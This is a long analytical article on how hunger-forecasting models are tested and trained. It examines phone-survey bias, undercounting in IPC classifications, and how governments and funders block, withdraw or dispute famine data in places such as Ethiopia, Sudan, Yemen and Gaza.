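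Kopp and colleagues also tested the accuracy of each model's uncertainty estimates. A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95 times in 100. XGBoost's intervals contained the survey result only 25% of the time in Nigeria and 19% in Chad. To produce them, the researchers trained 100 versions of the model on resampled data and measured how much the predictions varied, the same method WFP uses for its intervals. If all 100 versions make the same mistake, the interval is narrow and wrong. The Gaussian process's intervals contained the survey result 99% of the time in Nigeria and 97% in Chad, but in Nigeria they were 34 percentage points wide on average. A range such as 10% to 44% is less useful to a planner than a single figure, but it represents the uncertainty more accurately.

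Kopp and colleagues estimated hunger in the Nigerian states that WFP's phone surveys did not cover. The estimates began at around 20% and rose during 2023, at times passing 40% in several states, including Ebonyi and Bayelsa. No survey exists to check them. WFP had left these states out because they seemed relatively stable, and the researchers acknowledge that, because the omission was not random, their tests may overstate the model's accuracy there. They argue that a model trained on more volatile states should give intervals that are too wide for stable ones, which they consider the safer kind of error. That argument does not apply where worse conditions are the reason surveys are missing. The main analysis also left out Borno, Yobe and Adamawa, the three states at the centre of Nigeria's jihadist insurgency, because WFP averages their data over 30 days instead of 90.

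### New crises and continuing ones

Food crises tend to last, so a forecast that nothing will change is often right. Suppose 300 of 1,000 areas are in crisis this season. Next season, 270 of them still are, 30 have recovered, and 30 other areas have entered crisis. A no-change forecast is correct for 940 areas and identifies 90% of next season's crises. But it misses all 30 new crises, where a warning would be most useful.

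Busker and colleagues' models had an R² above 0.6 up to three months ahead and did better than a no-change forecast. The researchers separately tested whether the models predicted onsets, when an area moved from below Phase 3 to Phase 3 or worse. The models predicted 20% of the 96 onsets in herding areas, 20–50% of the 22 in areas that combine herding and farming, and none of the 35 in crop-farming areas, or roughly 15–20% of all 153 onsets. The test was strict because it counted a warning one period too early as a miss. False alarms were rare, at around 5% in the herding and mixed areas.

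FEWS NET's analysts did about as well as the models in those two kinds of area, though with more false alarms. In crop-farming areas, they predicted between a quarter and two thirds of onsets up to three months ahead. Busker and colleagues suggest that the analysts benefited from crop monitoring and seasonal weather forecasts that the models lacked.

Machefer and colleagues assembled data on 80 countries, but had labels from FEWS NET for only 28 of them and from the IPC and its West African counterpart, the Cadre Harmonisé, for 49. They trained models on past data, tested them on the next four months, and then moved the test period forward, so the training data could include earlier data from the test areas. One target was "crisis escalation", in which an area enters a crisis or an existing crisis gets worse. Without an area's earlier classifications as an input, the models predicted escalation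 poorly, largely because it made up less than 5% of cases in many test periods. The rest of the study is about predicting whether an area will be in crisis, new or ongoing.

On that easier question, the models' advantage over a no-change forecast was small. Machefer and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of crises found with the share of alerts that are correct. In areas whose status changed at some point, the two best models scored 0.77 and 0.79 on the IPC and Cadre Harmonisé labels, against 0.74 for no change. On FEWS NET's labels both scored 0.72, below the 0.74 for no change, although the researchers write in the text that all the models beat it. The models were clearly better on a measure of predicted probabilities, but the researchers note that this measure favours the models because a no-change forecast can only be yes or no.

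| Model | Data held back for testing | Result | No-change forecast | New crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WFP's HungerMap model (2022) | June and July 2021 | Average error of 7 points | 15 points, using the last survey only | No separate score |
| Busker and colleagues | 2019–2022 | R² above 0.6 up to three months ahead | Lower R² | About 15–20% predicted |
| Kopp and colleagues | Whole regions | Average error of 4.2 and 4.7 points | No comparison | No separate score |
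| Machefer and colleagues | Successive four-month periods | F1 of 0.72–0.79 in areas that changed | F1 of 0.74 | Poor results on escalation |

WFP's short-term forecasts face the same difficulty. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (Herteux, Räth and colleagues, 2023) predicted food consumption over 60 days in parts of Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen, leaving out regions without data. Hunger barely changed in most of the 60-day periods, so a method could score well by forecasting a nearly flat line. The researchers therefore also compared methods on periods of sharp deterioration, where the one they recommend, a type of neural network, had its clearest lead.

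### Who does not answer the phone

The forecasts by Herteux and colleagues and the tests by Kopp and colleagues rely on WFP's phone surveys, which also supply much of the data behind HungerMap. A phone survey misses people who have no phone, no signal or no way to charge a battery, and in a siege the whole network may go down. The sample can still look large enough when these people are missing. In Nigeria, WFP averaged about 450 interviews per state in each 90-day period, and about twice as many in Lagos, Kano and Abuja.

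Suppose 70% of the households in a region have a phone. Of these, 30% eat too little, compared with 60% of the households without a phone. The true rate is 39%, but a phone survey gives 30%. A model trained on such surveys will tend to predict 30% too. When its developers compare its prediction with the next phone survey, they will find almost no error, because that survey also misses the households without a phone.

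WFP gives some answers more weight to correct for this. But weighting fails if households without a phone are hungrier than similar households with one, as in the earlier example of displaced families who had sold their phones. To measure the difference, an agency would need to interview people without phones face to face. Errors in the labels are a separate problem for models trained on IPC phases.

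### The case for filling the gap

Supporters of these models argue that without them, planners often have only an old figure or none at all. WFP's results for Mali in August 2021 support this argument. The previous survey had found that 20% of people had poor or borderline food consumption. The model estimated 44%, and phone interviews found 52%. A planner relying on the old survey would have underestimated the share by 32 percentage points, compared with eight using the model.

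Yanyan Liu of the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) leads a team that forecasts hunger from prices, weather, conflict and other data that need no household interviews. IFPRI argues in the Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis* that the model "complements—not replaces" field data and is useful where assessments on the ground are limited or unavailable. The model can also give a signal months before the IPC publishes its classifications. The team trained it on three years of data from 52 countries and tested it on the following year, 2025. The nowcast identified 93% of the areas in Phase 3 or worse, and 61% of its alerts were correct. The team chose to prioritize finding crises over avoiding false alarms, which is reasonable if an alert only prompts someone to look more closely.

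These scores do not separate new crises from old ones, and the Food Security Portal gives no result for a no-change forecast. In the example with 1,000 areas, a model with the same scores would find 279 of the 300 crises and raise about 178 false alarms, while the no-change forecast would find 270 and raise 30. For 2025, the model could compare better or worse with a no-change forecast, depending on how many of that year's crises were new.

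WFP's developers likewise wanted a worsening estimate to trigger a rapid survey, and warned against using it for immediate decisions. Kopp and colleagues propose resuming surveys in a Nigerian state if the upper end of its interval stays above the threshold for high food insecurity for a set period. Such rules suit places that lack surveys because money is short, since an agency can shift its budget and send a team. Behind a front line, nobody can do the follow-up survey, so the nowcast may remain the only figure. A low estimate is an even bigger problem because it doesn't trigger a survey at all.

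The models also depend on the systems they are meant to complement. The latest FEWS NET classification was one of the most important inputs to Busker and colleagues' short-range forecasts. Their models' ability to predict onsets dropped sharply at four months, probably because that classification was no longer available so far ahead. Machefer and colleagues found less dependence. In their models that accept missing values, removing the previous classification as an input lowered scores by at most seven points. But they still needed thousands of past classifications to train the models, and new ones to check the forecasts.

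## Official hunger classifications as training labels

Developers train many hunger models on past IPC or FEWS NET classifications and test them against newer ones. Both steps assume the classifications are right.

A wrong label is harder to notice than a missing one. If no survey team entered a district, the developer can see that its row in the training table has no label. But if a working group recorded 15% for a district where 25% of people were in Phase 3 or worse, the row looks complete, and the developer trains on it like any other. If the row ends up in the test set, a model that correctly estimates 25% appears to be off by ten percentage points.

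Let Y be the true share of people in Phase 3 or worse in an area, L the recorded label, and e = L − Y the label error. With enough data, a model with inputs X approaches the average label among areas with those inputs:

E(L | X) = E(Y | X) + E(e | X)

If the errors are as often too high as too low, the last term is zero, and more data bring the model closer to the truth. If most errors go in one direction, the model reproduces them.

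### What a model of IPC phases predicts

A model trained on IPC figures predicts the phase a working group will agree on, so 90% accuracy means it matched the groups in 90% of areas. Such predictions can be useful because donors act on the published phase, but the accuracy figure does not show how often the model was right about hunger.

Working groups with the same evidence can also reach different results. *Inside the black box*, a companion to the undercounting study described below, examined 1,849 IPC assessments from 15 countries. The vast majority complied with the IPC's manual, but the manual allows a wide range of results for the same survey data. Groups in different places gave the same hunger indicators different weights, and some evidence suggested that the weights changed over time within one place. Two rows in a training table can therefore have identical inputs but different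 labels only because two groups judged the evidence differently.

A label that records only an area's phase also omits the share of people in that phase or worse. An area where 20% of people are in Phase 4 or worse gets the same label as one where 85% are, as long as fewer than 20% are in Phase 5 in both areas.

Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues compared FEWS NET and IPC projections for Somalia in 2026 and found that the two are not interchangeable, although they use the same scale, according to HeiGIT, a German geoinformation institute. If developers combine the sources to get more labels, a model trained on both could treat a change of source as a change in hunger.

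### Too many areas just below 20%

The IPC asked a team of American researchers to evaluate its system in 2021, according to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*. Hope Michelson, Erin Lentz, Kathy Baylis and Chungmann Kim published the main results in *Nature Food* in 2025, as *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*. They analysed 9,394 area assessments made in 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. The areas had 917 million inhabitants, or 2.8 billion if each person is counted every time a working group assessed their area.

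One of their methods, the bunching test, comes from tax research. If a higher tax rate starts at an income of $50,000 and unusually many people report $49,000, some of them have probably adjusted their income, or their tax return, to stay below the threshold. For hunger, the threshold between Phase 2 and Phase 3 is 20%.

Most working groups round this share to the nearest 5%, so the researchers counted how many areas had 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. There is no reason for true hunger to jump at 20%, so across thousands of areas the counts should rise and fall smoothly. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a fourth-degree polynomial) to the counts to estimate what they would be without the threshold. Because a bump near 20% would pull the curve towards it, they repeated the fit, leaving out a different count between 15% and 30% each time, and averaged the results. They then compared the real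 counts with the curve. The real counts should be higher than the curve at 20% or just above if groups were exaggerating hunger to attract money, and higher at 15% if they were holding figures down.

| Recorded share in Phase 3 or worse | Number of areas compared with the curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

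The surplus at 15% is about as large as the three shortfalls combined, as one would expect if groups had moved areas down from the higher values. The surplus also appeared when the researchers used other curves, unrounded figures, and different places and periods. They estimate that about 16.3 million people in need went uncounted as a result.

The test cannot identify which of the areas at 15% should be higher, and it would not detect an area at 15% whose true share was 40%. The manuscript states that 46% of the locations now in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or worse, but the test does not support that figure. If the curve predicts 100 areas at 15% and there are 146, the surplus of 46 is 32% of the areas at 15%. Phase 2 also includes areas with lower shares, so the surplus is an even smaller percentage of all Phase 2 areas.

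### The one-in-five estimate

For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers also had the survey indicators that the working groups had used, including the Food Consumption Score and measures of hunger and coping. Each indicator has its own cut-offs, so each gives a different estimate of the share of people in Phase 3 or worse. The researchers took a simple average of these estimates. If four indicators gave 18%, 24%, 30% and 36%, the average would be 27%, and a working group that recorded 20% would be seven percentage points below it.

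The indicator averages add up to 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, while the working groups counted 226.9 million. The difference is 66.2 million people, or 23% of the higher figure, which the researchers describe as about one in five. An earlier draft, *Global Population of Acutely Hungry is Underestimated by ¼*, put it at one in four. The working groups' count is 30.5% of everyone assessed, compared with about 39% for the indicator averages. In 14 of the 15 countries, the working groups' estimates were below the average more often than above it, in some areas by as much as 40 points.

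The researchers also tried using only the worst indicator in each area, reasoning that a household lacking food by any measure has a right to help. This method gives 488.2 million people, more than twice the official count, but they acknowledge that this figure probably overstates the crisis.

Applied to these 1,849 assessments, the bunching result implies that areas near the 20% line account for only about 4.3 million of the 66.2 million missing people. The one-in-five estimate therefore depends mainly on whether the average of the indicators is a fair standard of comparison.

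### Whether the average is a fair comparison

Nobody recorded the true number of hungry people, so the researchers could not check either figure against it. Going back to the households may not settle the matter. *Inside the black box* describes a 2023 attempt by Maxwell and colleagues, who used extensive interviews and observation but still found it extremely difficult to tell a household in Phase 4 from one in Phase 5.

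The IPC trains working groups not to simply average the indicators, because an indicator can be misleading in a particular place, as the Food Consumption Score probably was in Tete. FANTA, a US-funded nutrition project, found that pairs of indicators agreed only 42.7% of the time, and that changing the cut-offs could raise this to at most 61.4%.

The researchers answered part of this objection by recalculating the average with each indicator left out in turn. The average stayed above the working groups' figures every time, so no single indicator explains the gap. This check would not reveal a problem if different indicators were misleading in different places, or if most of the cut-offs classified too many people as hungry. Working groups may also lower their figures because they expect food aid. The researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, where they found a weak statistical link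 and could not rule the explanation out.

Rose and Collins (2025) made a similar comparison in *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems*, which WFP sponsored. CARI, WFP's own method, uses a fixed formula to classify each household by what it eats and how well it can cope. Across 1,044 area assessments in 11 countries, CARI put an average of 42% of people in its two worst classes, while the IPC put 29% in Phases 3 and 4. Eight of the countries were also in an earlier report by Lentz and her colleagues, and in seven of them the official figures differed from the calculated ones in the same direction.

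This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because three of CARI's four indicators were also in the average that Lentz's team used. If those indicators overstate hunger, both comparisons will make the IPC look too low. Some experts Rose and Collins interviewed worried that CARI overstates hunger, for example where diets are monotonous. The gap between CARI and the IPC also varies widely by country. In Afghanistan, CARI's average was 70% and the IPC's was 38%. In Djibouti and Guatemala there was no significant difference, and in Zimbabwe the CARI figure was 17% and the IPC figure was 26%.

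The bunching test is better evidence that groups hold figures down, at least near the threshold, because it does not rely on averaging the indicators. The researchers also used regression to estimate the weights that best predict the groups' figures from the indicators. The predictions had no bump below 20%, which suggests that the bump comes from the groups' deliberations rather than the surveys.

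### Why many people expected the opposite

Before analysing the data, the researchers interviewed 21 people who work with the IPC or use its results. Many believed the figures were too high. One donor said that members of a working group have an incentive to put more people "in crisis" because it brings in money. A former member thought the process probably overestimated the number of people in need. Nobody said the IPC was too cautious about Phases 3 and 4.

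The donor's reasoning is plausible because some working group members belong to agencies that need funds. But governments are members too, and some would prefer a lower figure or refuse to endorse a classification. The study found no sign of exaggeration on average, though it could still happen in a particular country.

Baylis suggests that the suspicion lowers the figures. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, she says committees seem to worry about being accused of overestimating, "so, when in doubt, they undercount". This would explain the bunching, but the researchers could not observe the committees' discussions.

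The IPC published the team's earlier report and a summary of it, which Baylis's research group reproduced (EDGE Lab, 2024). According to the summary, working groups follow the manual closely but, on average, identify fewer people in urgent need than the reference analysis. The summary does not give the number of people missed, and it notes that there is no true measure of accuracy for these classifications. The report recommended reviewing the cut-offs and repeating the study in five years. It also found that the IPC's projections were not systematically higher or lower than its later assessments. This suggests that the forecasts are consistent, but the two figures would also agree if working groups undercounted hunger both times.

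### Why noisier data may lower the count

The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more, as measured by the gap between the highest and lowest indicator in each area. As this gap grew, groups below the average tended to be further below it, and groups above the average tended to be closer to it.

Suppose the indicators in one area give 22%, 23%, 25% and 26%, and those in another give 6%, 14%, 32% and 44%. Both sets average 24%. The first area's working group might record 24%, while the second's, unsure which indicator to believe, chooses 18% to be safe. The first area is then classified as Phase 3 and the second as Phase 2.

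The one-sided pattern suggests that the groups were being cautious. If they had simply trusted different indicators, more disagreement should have produced larger gaps in both directions. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* also reports no undercount for Phase 4 or worse, where the guidance is clearer, which fits the idea that groups choose lower figures when uncertain.

Good judgement could also produce this pattern. In Tete, the best estimate was lower than the food score suggested. If high outliers are misleading more often than low ones, groups should end up below the average when the indicators disagree. But low indicators can also be misleading. A measure based on coping may miss a household that can no longer cope by selling things because it has already sold everything. A group that trusts the lowest indicator could therefore underestimate hunger among the worst-off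 households.

Weak data could make this worse, because fewer interviews add random error to each indicator and so tend to widen the differences between indicators. According to preliminary reports cited by the World Bank, only two of 18 countries could collect new data for the March 2026 round of the Cadre Harmonisé. IFPRI's *When crises disappear from view* (2026) warns of shrinking survey coverage in countries such as Somalia and Nigeria. If groups respond to uncertainty with lower figures, cuts to surveys could reduce the official count even if hunger stays the same. The researchers did not test this directly. They examined the reliability scores that the IPC gives its evidence, but one survey usually supplies all of an area's indicators, so those indicators all get the same score.

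### Training on 19% when the truth is 21%

Suppose 1,000 areas have the same rainfall, food prices and level of conflict, and 21% of people in each are in Phase 3 or worse. All 1,000 should be in Phase 3. Because the survey data are noisy, the working groups record 19% in 700 areas and 21% in the other 300.

A model cannot distinguish the two sets of areas because their inputs are identical. If its developer trains it to minimise squared error, it will predict the average label, which is 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 21 = 19.6%. It then puts all 1,000 areas in Phase 2, including the 300 that the working groups classified correctly.

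The developer now tests this model on new areas of the same kind, alongside another model that gives the true figure of 21%:

| Model's estimate | Average error against the labels | Phases that match the labels | Average error against the truth | Phases that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6% | 0.84 points | 70% | 1.4 points | 0% |
| 21% | 1.4 points | 30% | 0 points | 100% |

The developer can see only the two columns that use the labels, and would choose the model that misses every crisis.

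More training data would make the model more certain of the wrong figure, 19.6%, because the same kind of committee decision would produce the new labels. With 100 areas, the average label would usually be within 0.2 points of that figure, and with 10,000 areas, within 0.02 points.

The error can also make a model underestimate how much conflict increases hunger. If conflict makes the indicators disagree, and disagreement leads groups to record lower figures, then labels will understate hunger more in conflict areas than in peaceful ones. A model trained on these labels will produce estimates that are too low for areas behind a front line, even if its inputs there are accurate.

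Some apparent false alarms may also be correct. IFPRI's 2025 nowcast had 39% false alarms, but that figure would include any alert for an area that a working group had wrongly recorded at 15%. Without a separate record of hunger in those areas, nobody can tell how many alerts were wrongly counted as false.

Correcting the labels is difficult. A developer could multiply every IPC figure by 1.29 to match the researchers' total, but this would also raise figures in places such as Djibouti, where the official estimates were more often above the calculated ones than below them. The researchers warn that their methods cannot identify exactly which populations the count misses. Training directly on survey answers, as WFP did for HungerMap, avoids the committee's caution but loses its local knowledge. For Tete, the label would have been at least 44%, because that share of households had a poor food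 score.

The researchers suggest that working groups explain their reasoning when a figure differs substantially from the indicators. Developers could then keep a correction for local diets and give less weight to a figure that a group lowered only because it was unsure.

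## Famine data that are blocked, withdrawn or disputed

Data are politically shaped when someone with a stake in the result decides whether they are collected, who may see them or what they contain. Governments, armed groups and donors can stop others from collecting or publishing a figure, or dispute it until nobody knows which version to use. This differs from a working group lowering a figure out of caution, because the group still publishes one.

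| Route of influence | Case | What reaches a model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing access | Ethiopia after 2021 | No label, and often no local prices or clinic records |
| Preventing publication | Houthi-held Yemen, 2023 | No label, although a survey exists |
| Having a report withdrawn | North Gaza, December 2024 | A label that depends on when the developer downloaded the data |
| Stopping a monitor's funding | FEWS NET, 2025 | No new labels from that monitor for dozens of countries |
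| Contesting the population | North Gaza, December 2024 | A complete row that may contain the wrong number of people |

Refusing access usually removes input data as well as the label. In the two-zone district, for example, it removes the market prices that would have revealed the siege.

Withdrawing a report changes a model's risk estimates for similar places. Suppose an archive covers ten months of sieges, six of them in Phase 5. If three of the Phase 5 reports are withdrawn before a developer downloads the archive, three of the remaining seven months are in Phase 5. A model trained on them would put the risk of Phase 5 in a month of siege at 43% instead of 60%.

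### Governments that reject a finding

In June 2021 the IPC found that more than 350,000 people in Ethiopia's Tigray region were in Phase 5. The central government, which was at war with forces there, challenged the method and the conclusions. The IPC published the analysis with a note that the government had not endorsed it. In *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing* (Reuters, 2024), Masri, Nelson and colleagues reported that the government later expelled seven senior UN officials and blocked the IPC's access. By December 2024 the IPC had done no further analysis anywhere in Ethiopia, although an official said talks had recently begun. Ethiopia still had no usable figure in the 2026 global count.

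The IPC lost its record of the whole country because of a dispute over one finding about one region. A developer who trains a model on IPC classifications has the figure of 350,000 people but no data on what happened to them afterwards.

Sudan's government objected to evidence from Zamzam, a camp of about 500,000 displaced people in North Darfur. In January 2024 the medical charity MSF measured the upper arms of 659 randomly selected children there and found almost 25% acutely malnourished, above the IPC's Famine threshold of 15% for that measure. The head of the state health ministry told Reuters that MSF had exaggerated to raise money. MSF defended its statistics and called the findings unambiguous.

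The 25% malnutrition rate that MSF found among 659 children cannot be due to chance. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points, and even twice that margin would leave the rate above 15%. To refute the result, the ministry would have to show that MSF chose or measured the children wrongly. A wider screening in March and April found one child in three malnourished.

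Sudan's government also had military reasons to oppose a famine finding. It was fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) and expected weapons to reach them through a border crossing from Chad, which a famine finding would have increased pressure to open. The agriculture minister raised such concerns, and the IPC's manager, Jose Lopez, replied in July that they were outside the purpose of a famine review. The IPC reported Famine in Zamzam in August 2024, six months after MSF published its survey.

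In November 2024 the IPC announced that its own experts must take over an analysis within two weeks if evidence points to famine and a government is interfering or causing delay. The following month, Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC, calling the IPC's reports unreliable. The IPC went ahead without it and found Famine in at least five areas.

It is easier to publish a famine analysis without a government's cooperation than to collect the data for one. FSNWG (2026), a regional working group on food security, reports that the 2026 analysis of Sudan covered 56 of 195 localities and 8.3 million of 47.5 million people, about 17% of the population. Earlier analyses had covered the whole country. The group warns that its regional totals are not comparable with previous ones and are probably too low.

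### A figure that was too high

The Houthi movement, which governs northern Yemen from Sana'a, handpicked data collectors for food surveys in 2023, according to three WFP sources who spoke to Reuters. A member of the IPC working group said the Houthis then pressed for "emergency" classifications in towns where people had access to food, and threatened members who resisted. Four sources said the aim was to attract more aid.

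The Houthi aid authority denies this. It told Reuters that WFP had chosen half of the data collectors, that the surveys met agreed standards and that nobody had pressured the working group. Masri and colleagues could not establish how the collectors had gathered the data, so the case against the Houthis depends on anonymous sources.

A global IPC team reviewed the data from the Houthi-led analysis in Yemen and concluded that they overstated hunger. The IPC did not publish that analysis, and it withheld its own evaluation because of security concerns. Houthi-held areas went about two years without a published classification. A projection was available again by November 2025. ACAPS's *Yemen Joint Monitoring Report* (2025) put the number of people in Phase 3 or worse at 18.1 million nationwide, including 41,000 in Phase 5 in Houthi-held areas.

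A figure for part of a country can be mistaken for a national total. FAO (2026) reported in June that about five million people, or 47%, were in Phase 3 or worse in the areas controlled by Yemen's internationally recognised government, which implies an assessed population of under 11 million. In August, NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) described the five million as nearly half of the country's population. WFP's *Yemen* page puts the national figure at 18.3 million. Software that took the five million as a national total would show more than 13 million people leaving crisis, when the only change was the omission of the words "in Government-controlled areas".

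### How many people were left in North Gaza

On 23 December 2024 FEWS NET published an alert about North Gaza Governorate, where an Israeli offensive had nearly cut off food supplies since October. FEWS NET considered it highly likely that food consumption and child malnutrition had passed the Famine thresholds. Al Jazeera's *Retraction of US-backed Gaza famine report draws anger, scrutiny* (2024) reported that FEWS NET expected between two and 15 deaths a day from January to March unless Israeli policy changed.

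Direct measurements were scarce. The IPC's latest malnutrition data came from August and September, before conditions in the north worsened. Health workers had been unable to collect more data in the north since October. FEWS NET had no staff working in Gaza and relied on information from other organisations.

The dispute was over how many civilians remained. FEWS NET assumed in its alert that there were 65,000 to 75,000. The US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, called the data outdated and put the number at 7,000 to 15,000. COGAT, the Israeli military agency that coordinates aid to Gaza, gave 5,000 to 9,000, according to Middle East Eye's *Gaza famine warning withdrawn after US diplomat scolds USAID*. FEWS NET withdrew the alert at the request of its funder, USAID.

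In AP's *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*, USAID says it reviewed the report before publication, found discrepancies in the population estimates and other data, and asked FEWS NET to explain how they affected the forecast. USAID says FEWS NET published without resolving these points. FEWS NET had written in the alert that its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 people remained.

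The death forecast fits that claim. At the Famine threshold for deaths, two people would die each day in a population of 10,000 and 15 in a population of 75,000. FEWS NET appears to have accounted for the uncertainty about population in its forecast. But COGAT's whole range and part of Lew's are below 10,000, so the alert did not cover every disputed figure.

A smaller population does not by itself make famine less likely, because the thresholds are shares and rates. Population matters because it affects how much food there is per person. If 20 tonnes a day were entering the area, 70,000 people would have less than 300 grams each, and 10,000 people would have two kilograms each. If almost nothing is entering, both groups are starving. The population figure would still change how much food an agency should send, and a developer who used the wrong figure to calculate deliveries per person would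 give the model a bad input.

USAID had a legitimate question about the population, but withdrawing the alert was a poor way to settle it. FEWS NET could have added the lower estimates and left the alert online. It planned to reissue the alert in January 2025, but its whole website went offline that month. FEWS NET did not withdraw its November 2024 warning, in which it assumed a population of 75,000 to 95,000 and said that Famine would become the most likely outcome if food supplies did not rise dramatically (FEWS NET, 2024).

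### Thresholds, deaths and trucks

After the IPC classified Famine in Gaza Governorate in August 2025, Israel accused it of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% for this case and of disregarding the requirement on deaths. The IPC replied that it had changed nothing, because the 30% threshold applies to children's weight for their height and the 15% threshold to arm measurements.

The record supports the IPC on this point. In December 2024, more than eight months before the Gaza finding, Reuters gave 15% as the Famine threshold for arm measurements in Zamzam. Aid organisations in Gaza had trained health workers to measure arms because bombing had destroyed many clinics, along with their scales and height boards. It is still fair to ask whether 15% by arm measurement is as severe as 30% by weight and height, since the two methods often identify different children as malnourished.

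The objection about deaths is stronger. The IPC's reviewers had direct evidence on food and malnutrition, but they had to infer that deaths had passed the threshold because so few deaths from causes other than injury were being recorded. The IPC allows this inference when the other two conditions are well documented. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, considers the death rate the most important of the three conditions and argues that the IPC "bent its own rules to the breaking point". Israel's own restrictions on movement were among the reasons nobody could collect better data, so the missing death records are weak evidence that few people died.

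In December 2025, after a ceasefire, the IPC reported that nearly 2,000 people faced catastrophic hunger through April and that all of Gaza would be at risk of famine if fighting resumed and aid stopped. COGAT rejected the findings and said the aid entering Gaza significantly exceeded people's nutritional needs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). COGAT counted nearly 30,000 food trucks and more than 500,000 tons of food since the ceasefire began.

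If those figures are right, more than three kilograms of food a day entered for each of Gaza's roughly two million people. That need not contradict the IPC, because two thousand people are 0.1% of the population, and an average can hide families that cannot reach a distribution point or afford market prices. A model that relies mainly on truck counts would miss those families. Counting hungry households, however, cannot show whether too little food is entering Gaza or too little is reaching them.

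### When the funder stops the monitor

FEWS NET is less open to influence than the IPC from governments in the countries it covers. Its classifications follow the IPC's methods but need not reflect the consensus of national partners, as FEWS NET's *Monitoring & forecasting acute food insecurity for over 40 years* explains. It was therefore able to keep classifying northern Ethiopia after the IPC lost access. However, it depends on a single funder.

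In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET's website and data went offline. FEWS NET published one report in May and relaunched in late June (Mersie, 2025, *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*). FEWS NET (2025) called the outage a "brief pause" during a review of aid programmes, and promised to restore full coverage and fill the gaps in its data over the following months.

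Some of those gaps are permanent. A trader's books may still show in July what maize sold for in March, but a household cannot reliably recall what it ate during one week that month. Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen?* reported that Chemonics, the main contractor behind the forecasts, was also waiting for at least $100 million in US payments that spring and had laid off more than 60% of its US staff.

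FEWS NET's last analysis note on Gaza dates from November 2025. In August 2026 it also stopped reporting on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who heads the charity Refugees International, noticed that Somalia was a grey outline on the website's map. A 14 August brief on the year's peak needs left out all three countries.

Earlier in the year, FEWS NET (2026) had projected that 115 to 125 million people in the countries it covers would need food aid in December, with more than 10% of them in Yemen and 5–10% in Afghanistan. Leaving out those two countries alone removes at least 17 million people from the total. *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), FEWS NET's June outlook for Somalia, had warned of famine there if flooding was extreme.

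The State Department, which had taken over FEWS NET from USAID, told NPR that reporting on particular countries had always varied with need, policy priorities, access, cost-efficiency and other factors. Konyndyk said the reporting stopped because it would have documented the damage done by US aid cuts. WFP had been feeding about two million people a month in Somalia, but by August 2026 it was feeding 350,000, on half rations. Shah (2026) warned in *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation* that the world would lose information on 38.1 million people facing crisis levels of hunger.

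Low need cannot explain the choice of countries. Difficult access or high cost might, but the department did not say which factor applied. Its list also includes policy priorities, so its statement is consistent with Konyndyk's explanation but does not confirm it. On 31 August the department said that reporting on the three countries would resume in September, but it is unclear whether it did.

In September the IPC reported a new risk of Famine in Somalia because of expected flooding. It then collected new evidence on displaced people around the town of Baidoa, and its *SOMALIA* (2026) reported that the risk had receded by November because the severe flooding had not come. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) listed both Somalia and Yemen among the places of highest concern. Because of the halt, aid agencies therefore lost a second opinion and a longer forecast for Somalia, but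 they still had other sources.

### What a refusal reveals

An authority's refusal can itself be evidence. Suppose 100 districts have the same rainfall and prices, and 20 of them are in crisis. The authority knows roughly which ones, and refuses access to 12 of those 20 and to eight of the other 80. The probability that a closed district is in crisis is then:

P(crisis | refused) = 12 / (12 + 8) = 60%

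Survey teams reach the remaining 80 districts, eight of which are in crisis. A model trained on these districts learns a risk of 10% and applies it to the closed districts, where the actual risk is 60%. Because of the refusals, data are missing not at random, and the model's inputs cannot correct for this because they are the same in every district.

To correct the estimate, an analyst has to judge how often this authority refuses access when it has nothing to hide, because the data do not show this. If ordinary security concerns had led the authority to close 24 of the calm districts instead of eight, the risk in a closed district would be 12 out of 36, or 33%.

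A fixed rule that treats every unpublished analysis as a sign of concealed hunger would fail in Yemen, because the model would raise its estimate for towns where the IPC's reviewers thought the unpublished figure was already too high. Authorities can also adapt to such rules. Once agencies raise an alarm whenever a survey permit is refused, an authority may prefer to admit the survey team and steer it to a garrison town.

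When the funder halted reporting, every district in Somalia lost data at once, so the gap did not help to distinguish a starving district from a safe one. Comparing countries may be more informative, because the United States had cut aid to all three before the reports stopped. If a donor tends to stop monitoring places where it has stopped providing food, need and missing data will rise together.

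### Pressure on an automated system

Shah argues that AI, satellite images, mobile technology and locally collected data should modernise early warning. The case for this is good where officials intimidate analysts. The IPC was so worried about its Gaza analysts that it hid their identities even from one another. They joined video calls with their cameras off, under names such as "Analyst 1". Houthi officers cannot threaten a model, and satellites can photograph fields without a permit. Software can also publish results on a fixed date without a minister's approval.

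The people who run forecasting software can come under pressure. The Somalia National Bureau of Statistics' *Biannual update on food and nutrition security crisis risks* (2025) uses statistical modelling to issue alerts by district, including 41 at the critical level in November 2025. Nothing suggests that the bureau altered these alerts, but a government body that publishes a model can choose its data, set the alert threshold, or stop publishing. Forecasts can also become unavailable without anyone disputing them, as happened when the US aid freeze took FEWS NET offline.

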